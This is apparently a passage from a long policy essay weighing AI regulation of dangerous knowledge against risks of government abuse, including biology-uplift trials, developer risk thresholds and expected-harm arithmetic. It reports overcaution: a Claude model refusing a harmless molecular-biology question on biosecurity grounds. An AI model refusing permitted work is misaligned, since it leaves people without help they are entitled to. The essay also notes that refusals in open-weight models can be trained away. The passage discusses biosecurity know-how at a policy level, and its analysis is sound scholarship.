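Defenders of free access still need a way to deal with people who misuse what they learn. Howard proposes that governments regulate the use of models but not their training. A hospital that relied on AI for diagnosis would have to meet strict rules. A company that connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and in some cases pass an audit first. Howard restated the idea in April 2024, warning that if the law made developers liable for everything people did with a general-purpose tool, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make one (quoted in Willison, 2024).

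The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and would profit from lighter rules, uses hammers as an example of this approach. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, and nobody writes a special law on how to manufacture hammers.

The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews works in roughly this way. A business that buys or sells fake reviews breaks the rule whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, but the company that built the chatbot does not. A chatbot could hardly enforce the ban, because a customer writing an honest review and a spammer writing a fake one may type the same request. The virus question raises the same difficulty. American law also makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt to. People may still ask how a virus grows, but someone who starts growing one as a weapon can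 be imprisoned even if nobody has fallen ill.

Another advantage of regulating use is that it can continue after a product goes on sale. An article in Fortune (2026) pointed out that nobody can certify a system in advance for every tool it might operate, including tools that don't exist yet. It recommended continuous checks on real-world behaviour, similar to the rules for driving or practising medicine.

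Rules on use can also become very broad. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* points to the criticism that they often cover far more than their market-friendly reputation suggests. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca) that nobody could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT, and called regulating the more extreme risks use by use a "losing game of whac-a-mole". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI laws target large developers rather than models or uses.

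### When punishment comes too late

The hardest objection to this case is that punishment after a mass-casualty attack comes too late. A prison sentence deters people who expect to survive and care about what happens to them afterwards. Some people in what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual would not care. If a virus killed millions, convicting the person who released it would save nobody, and no individual or company could pay for the damage.

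Mill discussed a smaller version of this problem, the sale of poisons. He accepted that the state may prevent crimes as well as punish them, but thought prevention was much easier to abuse, because nearly anything a free person does could make some crime easier. He thought the state could ban poison if people used it only for murder, but because it also has good uses, he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale. He suggested that the seller instead record the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose, which would delay honest buyers by only a few minutes and provide evidence against a poisoner.

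An AI company could keep a similar register of people who ask about advanced virology, and the application forms for trusted access already collect some of the same details. But a record of what people wanted to know is more useful to a bad government than a record of who bought arsenic. The register would also do little to stop an attacker who doesn't mind getting caught.

Howard's better reply is to guard the things an attacker needs besides knowledge. Someone who has learned how to make a virus still needs equipment and materials. Howard's examples are chemical laboratories and benchtop DNA printers, which make genetic material to order. He admits that securing all those machines would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. Securing them could also stop an attacker who learned from a textbook or a foreign open-weight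 model, which a rule for American chatbots could not. Combined with laws against preparing an attack, this approach would let the state act before anyone died, and the state would not have to decide what people may read.

This works best for biological and nuclear weapons, which require physical materials. A hacker needs little more than a computer, so Howard has to rely mostly on defenders having good tools to stop cyberattacks. He also reasons that an AI system able to exploit a weak laboratory could help us find and secure that laboratory. That is true only if inspectors get the model before attackers do, which seems to be an argument for some delay before release.

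Free access might also increase surveillance. If anyone can learn to make a pathogen, the state has more reason to watch who buys the equipment and what they do with it, which could lead to Bostrom's Panopticon. Howard strongly opposes monitoring personal computers, but he says little about how closely a government would have to watch laboratories. A government could both guard laboratories and limit what AI answers, since neither measure is likely to stop everyone. Howard's reply reduces the need to limit answers, but limits would still have some use.

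### Who would accept a narrow ban

Several defenders of free access would make an exception for weapon instructions. Mchangama and White write that most people agree AI should not give users a blueprint for chemical or biological weapons, and they want guardrails against "real and serious harms". They object to the much vaguer rules that companies have added. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's think tank judges restrictions by whether they are necessary, proportionate and transparent. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied these tests to subjects such as political speech, hate speech and defamation. A published ban on working instructions for a biological weapon could plausibly pass the tests, but a ban on virology probably could not.

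Mill's remark about a poison with no use except murder suggests he might have accepted such a ban too, and Brown does not rule one out. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post that warns against letting any one party have "a monopoly on intelligence", still accepts that developers should train guardrails into their models. It objects to pursuing perfect safety, which it predicts will fail and take away people's liberty.

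Howard would be harder to persuade. A company can block weapon instructions on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away. If the law held developers responsible for every altered copy, they could not safely publish open models, and only a few companies would have the full models, which is the monopoly Howard wants to prevent. A ban covering only chatbots on company servers would avoid this, but an attacker could then download an open model instead.

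## The case for writing every rule as if a bad government will use it

The third group worries less about attackers or readers than about the official who enforces the rule. It advises writing every rule as if a bad government will use it. Writers thinking about parliaments and constitutions developed this advice long before AI.

### Knaves, angels and bad rulers

In the 1740s the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, took up a maxim he credited to earlier political writers, that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave" who cares only about his private interest. The laws then have to make it worth such a man's while to serve the public. Otherwise, citizens can rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which Hume called no security at all.

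Hume found it strange that the maxim of treating everyone as a knave could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and explained it by the way people behave in groups. A man risks his good name if he cheats for his own benefit, but if he cheats for his party, he wins its approval and soon learns to ignore its opponents. Voting makes this worse because a selfish majority decides for the whole assembly, as if it had no honest members. A lawmaker can therefore think well of most officials and still write rules to guard against dishonest ones.

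Alexander Hamilton borrowed the maxim from Hume's essay, and James Madison made a similar argument for the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist 51* (1788). "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. Since men govern men, he argued, a constitution must first enable the government to control the people, and then oblige it to control itself. Madison saw elections as the main control, but he thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" as well, such as dividing power among officials whose ambitions set them against each other.

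Quoting Madison only against regulation overlooks the first of those two tasks. A government that could not stop someone from releasing a virus would also fail his test. Madison also feared that a majority might oppress everyone else, but he hoped that in a country with enough different interests, a majority would seldom unite behind an injustice. That hope may be optimistic for AI, given how many people in Mchangama's 33-country survey opposed letting AI generate offensive content.

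In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. The natural answers, "the wisest" or "the best", don't help because nobody knows how to get such rulers reliably. Popper preferred to ask how we can organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought rulers had rarely been better than average, morally or intellectually, but his argument requires only that they are sometimes bad.

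Popper later wrote, in *On the Theory of Democracy*, published by Der Spiegel in 1987, that all that counts in a democracy is whether people can remove the government without bloodshed. By this test, some powers over AI are much more dangerous than others. Wrongly banning a page of virology harms science a little, but voters can still remove the government. If an official controls what chatbots tell voters about the government's record, they may never learn of the reasons to remove it.

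### Planning for worse than average

The economists Brennan and Buchanan argue for designing laws around dishonest officials, even though most officials are probably fairly honest. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (1985), a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*, compares this to hiring a builder. A sensible customer checks the builder's reputation and rejects anyone who looks likely to cheat. The customer's lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the customer will need it if the builder does cheat.

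They also argue that bad behaviour does more harm than good behaviour does good. Suppose half of all monopolists charge as much as they can, while the other half charge the price a competitive market would set. In their model, the harm from a monopoly grows with the square of the gap between what it produces and what a competitive market would produce:

harm = k × (gap)²

Half of the monopolists do the maximum harm and the rest do none, so the average harm is half the maximum. A monopolist with the average gap, which is half the maximum gap, would do only a quarter of the maximum harm. Anyone who plans for that monopolist therefore underestimates the average harm by half. A single imaginary monopolist would need about 71% of the maximum gap to give the right answer, which is worse than average but still some way from the worst possible.

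Brennan and Buchanan think the same holds for officials. The exact square relationship comes from a model of prices, and nobody has drawn such a curve for censorship, but a similar shape is plausible. A slightly partisan regulator might block a few answers that it should have allowed, while a ruthless one might use the same power to keep its party in office.

Power may also attract the wrong people. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidder would probably be whoever intended to exploit it most. Likewise, Brennan and Buchanan expect political offices to go to people who badly want power over others. Howard made a similar prediction about the offices that would oversee AI companies.

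They admit that tight rules have a drawback, because they restrain good officials as well as bad ones. For example, a constitutional requirement to balance the budget might stop far-sighted politicians from steadying the economy. In AI, a fixed list of forbidden weapon instructions could leave an honest official unable to act on a danger that nobody had foreseen. Hume had noticed this difficulty with the British Crown, whose powers might be too great for an ambitious king and too small for a weak one.

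Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, argue that lawmakers who design for knaves and get angels lose some efficiency at most, far less than they lose if they design for angels and get knaves. They also find a gap in Buchanan's theory, which seems to need angels to write and enforce the rules. Hume didn't need angels. He thought the British constitution survived because the Crown could buy the votes of individual members of Parliament with well-paid offices, which stopped Parliament as a whole from seizing all the power.

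That is a poor model for an AI agency, but it suggests looking for people with selfish reasons to prevent abuse. A political party has such a reason only if it expects to lose an election one day, because its opponents will then inherit any power it creates.

A suspicious lawmaker can still make the mistake of comparing a real government with an imaginary alternative. In a 1969 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), the economist Harold Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach", in which someone concludes that the world needs fixing because it differs from an ideal. Demsetz wanted people to compare real institutions with each other, and warned them against assuming that an alternative must be better, that it can have no drawbacks, or that people could be different.

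This objection applies equally to anyone who compares a careless AI company with a wise and honest regulator, or a corrupt regulator with companies that always behave responsibly. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz's own famous earlier paper on property rights was a perfect example of the error.

### Patel on vague words

In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), took this as a warning about AI regulation in general. He objected to a government threatening to destroy a company for refusing its terms. But he thought the Pentagon was entitled to turn the contract down, and that he would probably have done so himself, since an army can't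 depend on technology that a supplier might switch off.

Patel thinks AI will make a bad government more dangerous. American officials can already obtain huge amounts of personal data without a warrant, but have never had enough staff to go through it. He estimates that software could examine a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold every year. If so, the high cost of surveillance has been people's main protection against it.

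He thinks terms that might appear in a safety law, including "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk", "can mean whatever the government wants them to mean". He imagines that if a model tells users the administration's tariffs are misguided, officials could call it deceptive and manipulative and ban its release. If it refuses to help with mass surveillance, they could call it a threat to national security. They could even forbid companies to train any model with its own sense of right and wrong, arguing that a model which might refuse an unconstitutional order is an autonomy risk.

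The last example is the most troubling, because the official might not have to lie. A model that refuses orders is harder to control, and people who study AI safety have good reasons to worry about that. Amodei's proposal would let the government block releases over loss of control, and an official could abuse that power in the way Patel fears. His other examples don't work as well against limits on dangerous knowledge, because an official would struggle to describe criticism of tariffs as instructions for growing a virus. Patel's argument is much stronger against a law about "national security" than against one about biological weapons, though officials could still stretch the biological weapons law to cover ordinary biology.

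Patel cites the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001, as a precedent. It let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used this to collect the phone records of nearly everyone in America, reasoning that all of them were relevant because some might prove useful later. A secret court approved the programme, which ran for years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. A federal appeals court rejected the agency's interpretation in 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection that year, so the checks did eventually work. But the word "relevant" had seemed harmless, and for most of that time few people outside the government knew how broadly it was being interpreted.

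Patel's second piece of evidence is what the Pentagon did without any AI law. It used a power that Congress had included in a 2018 defence bill to keep components from the Chinese company Huawei out of military hardware. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Patel traces to the need to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. He asks what officials would do with a law written for AI if they can already do this with laws about hardware and steel.

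Patel thinks some regulation is inevitable, and grants that it could help with the collective action problem among AI companies. But he says he does not know how to design "a regulatory architecture for AI" that would not tempt a government to take control of the technology. He would rather ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses such as AI-powered mass surveillance. He would also let companies give their models different values, so that users could choose among them.

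A ban on uses, like Howard's version, may come too late. Patel's admission is more useful than his remedy because it presents the problem as one of design, and a drafter can remove some of the vagueness he complains about.

### Harm without a tyrant

A government can misuse a safety rule without wanting to silence anyone. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live in other countries, and many of the benefits of preventing it would come after the next election, so politicians have rather weak reasons to prevent it. They have much stronger reasons to build weapons before their rivals do and to please well-organised groups at home. Some opponents of AI regulation conclude that governments would use fear of AI to protect those groups and would keep developing the most dangerous military uses themselves.

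*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, tells four short stories about how this might happen. In the first, Alice works on safety at an AI company and suspects a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager orders her to drop the matter and fix the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve the release until she does, even though everyone knows the regulations are out of date. Amodei's warning about fixed lists of requirements describes almost the same situation.

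In the second story, two researchers want computing power for a harmless experiment to understand how models work. The regulator refuses, while approving large requests from military contractors that know how to fill in its forms. One researcher had assumed that an agency created to reduce extinction risk would do so. The other replies that a broad coalition with incompatible aims created the agency, and that it follows procedures more than it pursues goals.

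In the third story, the United States shuts down its AI companies after a frightening film. Researchers move abroad, and within four years AI is as advanced as before, but in countries that care less about safety. In the fourth, the law requires a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which makes every useful open-weight model illegal. Three AI companies end up manufacturing over half of America's goods.

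1a3orn doesn't expect all of this to happen, and some of the stories contradict each other. They illustrate a pattern, and a supporter of regulation could write four in which regulation turns out well. The post does mention one real case, the American law that requires environmental reviews of major projects. 1a3orn writes that the law, as officials enforce it, has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones.

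Other environmental laws, such as the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals, worked much better and did roughly what their supporters hoped. Those bans named particular substances, whereas the review law created a procedure that anyone with a good lawyer could use to delay a project. A few cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that a law's form affects how easily people can turn it to another purpose.

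### Disorder and dictatorship

*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) treats the choice of institutions as a trade-off between two kinds of loss, disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is the harm private people do to one another, such as theft, fraud or violence. Dictatorship is the harm the state and its agents do, such as seizing property or killing opponents. A stronger state can reduce disorder, but it also has more power to abuse.

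Djankov and colleagues arrange institutions along a curve that runs from private settlement through lawsuits and regulation to state ownership. Each step reduces disorder but increases the risk of dictatorship. The best choice minimizes the total loss from both, and it differs between countries because some can control disorder with less state power than others. A country can therefore harm itself by copying an institution that works elsewhere, and Djankov and colleagues argue that this happened when colonial powers exported their legal systems. An AI law written for a country with independent courts might do similar harm in a country without them.

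An invented example shows how the trade-off might work for dangerous information. A broad rule lets an agency block any AI answer it considers a threat to public safety, while a narrow rule covers only working instructions for weapons on a list. In this example, neither rule protects anyone under a bad government, and the gains and losses are as follows.

| | Good government | Bad government |
|---|---|---|
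| Broad rule | +10 | −40 |
| Narrow rule | +7 | −5 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance of a bad government, the broad rule is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p*, or 10 − 50*p*, on average. The narrow rule is worth 7(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 7 − 12*p*. The broad rule is better only when *p* is below about 8%. It becomes worse than having no rule when *p* is above 20%, while the narrow rule does so only above about 58%.

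If AI could help someone start an epidemic, the broad rule might be worth 100 under a good government and the narrow rule 70. The broad rule is then better if 30 is greater than 65*p*, so the threshold rises to about 46%. A person who thinks the danger is enormous can accept considerable political risk, and two people who trust the government equally may disagree about which rule to pass.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If more powerful AI also made a bad government ten times more harmful, as Patel's argument suggests it might, the losses would be 400 and 50, and the threshold would fall back to 8%. But a bad government might not want an epidemic either. If both rules protected people equally well under a bad government, the threshold would be about 9% in the first case and 86% in the second. The chance *p* also has to cover every government that will inherit the law, including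 those whose leaders are still unknown.

### Power without a rule

Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, has for years called for more government oversight of AI, but he opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Critics called people like him hypocrites. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) replied that the critics were reducing a complicated question to a single scale from less government control to more. How a government intervenes, on what terms and for what purpose can matter more than how much it intervenes. A person might support a law that lets the fire chief close streets for public safety, and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes.

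This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but a follower of Hume would ask why the law let the chief demand bribes. Wiblin comes close to Hume's point when he suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits on the military's use of AI because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor.

Without a new rule, however, a bad government would still have the power to act. The Pentagon used old laws against Anthropic, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without a new AI statute. Patel presents the old laws as a reason not to write a new one, but they are also evidence that a bad government doesn't need one. The invented example is therefore too generous in treating the absence of a rule as harmless under a bad government. A new law could reduce that harm if it clearly defined when the government may act and stopped officials from using the older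 powers instead. If it left those powers in place, it would only give officials another one to abuse.

Without a rule, companies also decide for themselves what their models will do. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson objects that Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public". Thompson thinks that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested, no government would let a private company set the terms on which the army may use it. He also quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, who asks what "autonomous" and "defensive" would mean in a contract that limited AI weapons, and worries that the company would get to decide. Patel's complaint about vague laws applies here too, because vague words give power to whoever interprets them, in this case the company instead of the government.

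Patel replies that AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb, and free countries did not let their governments take over every factory. He also expects many companies to compete, so that no single one could dictate to the rest of society. He agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. His position therefore depends on his forecast about competition, and if that is wrong, he would want the state to have far more power than he proposes now.

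Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, fears both very powerful AI companies and a central AI regulator. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem", and that he had first defended open-weight models partly to spread that power around. He expects interest groups to capture any central regulator and use it to protect jobs, and he fears that rules written too early will be hard to undo. Ball still thinks catastrophic risks are the ones governments are best placed to deal with, and he supported California's transparency law, SB 53, after opposing a stricter bill the year before.

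Finally, a rule too weak to abuse may also be too weak to protect anybody. A law that banned only complete recipes for a few listed pathogens would be hard for a dishonest official to abuse. But it would also let a chatbot explain to an attacker why the last experiment failed, or help with a pathogen that wasn't on the list. Such a law might stop fewer than half of all capable attackers, and in the model drawn from Bostrom's arithmetic, even stopping half hardly reduces the risk.

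The invented example hides this problem by assuming that the narrow rule gives 70% of the protection. If the broad rule is worth 100 under a good government and the narrow one only 10, the broad rule is better unless the chance of a bad government is above 72%. Anyone who proposes a narrow rule therefore has to show that it would stop attackers, not only that officials could not abuse it.

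## How much does AI add to what an attacker could find anyway?

Restricting a chatbot is worthwhile only if its answers would help an attacker more than a search engine would. If they would help a lot more, defenders of free access are asking everyone else to live with a real danger. How much more they would help is largely a question of fact, and researchers have tried to answer it by giving some people AI and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. Most of this work is on biology.

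### Ways to measure uplift

The cheapest method is to give the model alone a written test. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists. Such a score measures the model's knowledge, but not whether an untrained person could get that knowledge out of the model, notice the model's mistakes and act on what they learned.

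Researchers get closer to an answer by setting people tasks on a computer, such as planning an experiment or writing code to analyse genetic data. These tasks test how people work with a model, but not lab skills such as keeping cells alive. Biologists learn much of that work by watching and practising, and they call what they learn tacit knowledge because it is hard to put into words.

A trial in a real laboratory tests practical skill too, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless stand-ins and leave out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as buying materials without attracting attention.

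All of these studies need a control group that uses only the internet. Otherwise, researchers might credit AI with things that people could have found through a search engine. In early 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND each ran such a comparison on planning and information-gathering tasks, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time.

Developers have run few such trials. For a 2025 model, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without access to a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed that trial but none for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose 2024 study tested an older model. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to put stricter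 safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But with groups that small, one unusually able participant can change the result.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of practical laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet only and 77 to work with the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off.

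Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its published genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them a list of supplies that included things they didn't need. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

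The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Very few participants in either group completed all three.

| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
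| Cell growing, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

In the first row, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The P value is the chance of seeing at least this much benefit if AI made no difference. AI's advantage in growing cells narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold among all participants but meets it among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions.

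Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

Participants with AI also got further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

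The models were much worse at choosing DNA fragments and chemicals for the assembly task, and often made errors that a trained biologist might have caught but a novice could not. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end of the trial, people with AI found it less useful than they had in the second week, while people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

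So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated afterwards that, with so few finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

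The AI of mid-2025 does not seem to have turned beginners into virologists in eight weeks, though it probably helped them a little. The trial provides much weaker evidence about the AI of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### Larger effects on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, got a very different result with models from about the same period. They gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it.

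With AI, average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. That is about three and a half times as high, which is a large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe it as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

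The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so people who learn to use AI well, or trust it more, could get more help from the same model.

The two trials are compatible because Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could work out an answer, while Hong and colleagues tested whether they could make something work in the laboratory. A novice with AI can apparently answer a virology question correctly and still contaminate the cells. For now, the need for practical skill gives some protection without government enforcement. But that protection is unreliable, since people can gain the skill with practice, and an attacker might have longer than eight weeks.

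### Whether the information is available anyway

A fact can be public and still be out of reach for someone who doesn't know what to search for or which of several conflicting pages to believe. Zhang and colleagues' control group had the whole internet and plenty of time, and still got about 95% of the answers wrong. Opponents of restrictions often argue that the information is available anyway. If they mean that the facts are on the internet, this result is evidence against their argument.

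However, one of the eight tests supports the objection. In a long virology exercise, the researchers gave every human participant the key published paper, and those with AI scored slightly lower than those without it, 53% against 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that with the paper in hand, participants mainly had to read rather than do a difficult search. If so, much of what AI adds is finding the right source, and an attacker who already has the source gains less. But this test is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

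The objection is stronger if it means that another chatbot will answer. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher and a colleague asked two Claude models and four leading open-weight models one harmless question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The colleague, an expert who had written the question, gave 75% to Claude Opus 5's answer and 85% to the best open-weight answers, one of which cost five cents.

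A single question about sample preparation can't establish that an open-weight model would help as much with a weapon. But it shows that both trials have the wrong baseline for some policy decisions. Hong et al. and Zhang et al. kept all AI away from their control groups, so they measured what AI as a whole adds to the internet. A government that orders American companies to refuse virology questions needs to know how much their chatbots add for someone who already has the internet and the best open-weight model. For an attacker who knows how to use both, that amount can't be larger than what AI as a whole adds, and it may be close to zero if open-weight models are nearly as good.

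### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains the two thresholds the company uses to sort its models by chemical and biological weapons capability. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

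Anthropic judges that its recent models have reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it has sounded less sure about CB-2 over time. In June 2026 it called the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that this model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

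Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. The commentator Mowshowitz quotes parts of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams used the model on research problems, some involving viruses that infect only bacteria, and graders rated their reports. No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5, and 27 of 32 participants said they could not have done the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. These figures are people's estimates, which are weaker evidence than a control group's results. The model also overrated small changes to existing work and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

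Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision, but wants to know what score would have changed it. He also doubts that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the September decision depended heavily on tests with human participants and graders. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May. The threshold has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and sells the models, but admitting that a model can help make a known weapon is unlikely to help sales.

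A yes-or-no threshold also fits badly with a risk that grows gradually. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which of an attacker's bottlenecks a model removes. OpenAI's latest tests include predicting the results of unpublished experiments and carrying out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, according to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. These tests measure what the model can do by itself, so they don't show how much it would help a person.

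Developers also see what people ask for. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company had blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, better at spreading and evading immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to vaccines. Applying for a grant also involves disclosing the planned research to a funder. Reports like this show that people make worrying requests, but not how much an answer would have added to what they could find anyway.

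In the same report, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. Those models included Claude Opus 4, one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for today's models, and it has added stronger safeguards. The only large laboratory trial ended before Anthropic's assessment changed, and nobody has repeated it with the newer models at anything like the same scale.

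### The arithmetic of rare disasters

A small uplift could matter a great deal if an attack would kill enough people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups try to start an epidemic each decade, that each has a 0.1% chance of success, and that a success kills a million people. If AI raises the chance to 0.3%, the expected deaths per decade are:

without AI: 10 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

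with AI: 10 × 0.003 × 1,000,000 = 30,000

AI therefore adds 20,000 expected deaths, even though 997 out of 1,000 attempts still fail. A rule that prevented half of the extra successes would prevent 10,000 of those deaths on average. Stopping half of the attackers would do less good in the model based on Bostrom's arithmetic, where there may be so many capable attackers that one of the rest would often succeed.

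A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could not detect this change directly. If 76 people each had a 0.1% chance of success and 77 each had a 0.3% chance, the probability that nobody succeeded would be about 74%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 7,800 people in each group, roughly a hundred times as many.

Waiting for real attacks would not settle the question either. The chance of at least one success in a decade would rise from about 1% to about 3%, so there would probably be no epidemic in that time in either case. Some people would conclude that the danger had been imaginary, and others that the safeguards had worked.

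Researchers can do better by measuring the separate steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with an independent 25% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If AI raises each step's chance by a quarter, to about 31%, the chance of completing all five triples to about 0.3%. Hong and colleagues saw an improvement of a quarter in the task of growing cells, but not in every task. Detecting an improvement from 25% to 31% at one step would take about 800 people in each group, which is expensive but possible. With 153 people in all, the chance of detecting it is about one in seven.

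This arithmetic can be abused, because anyone can choose the numbers. If the chance of success rose from 0.001% to 0.003%, AI would add only 200 expected deaths. In the original example, if AI also persuaded ten more groups to try, there would be 60,000 expected deaths instead of 30,000. The real values are uncertain by several powers of ten, so an official who wants a sweeping law can always find a frightening combination. The sum also leaves out the lives that AI saves. If unrestricted biology models sped up vaccines and medicines that saved more than 20,000 people a decade, a restriction that delayed them could cause more deaths than it prevented.

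### Cyberattacks

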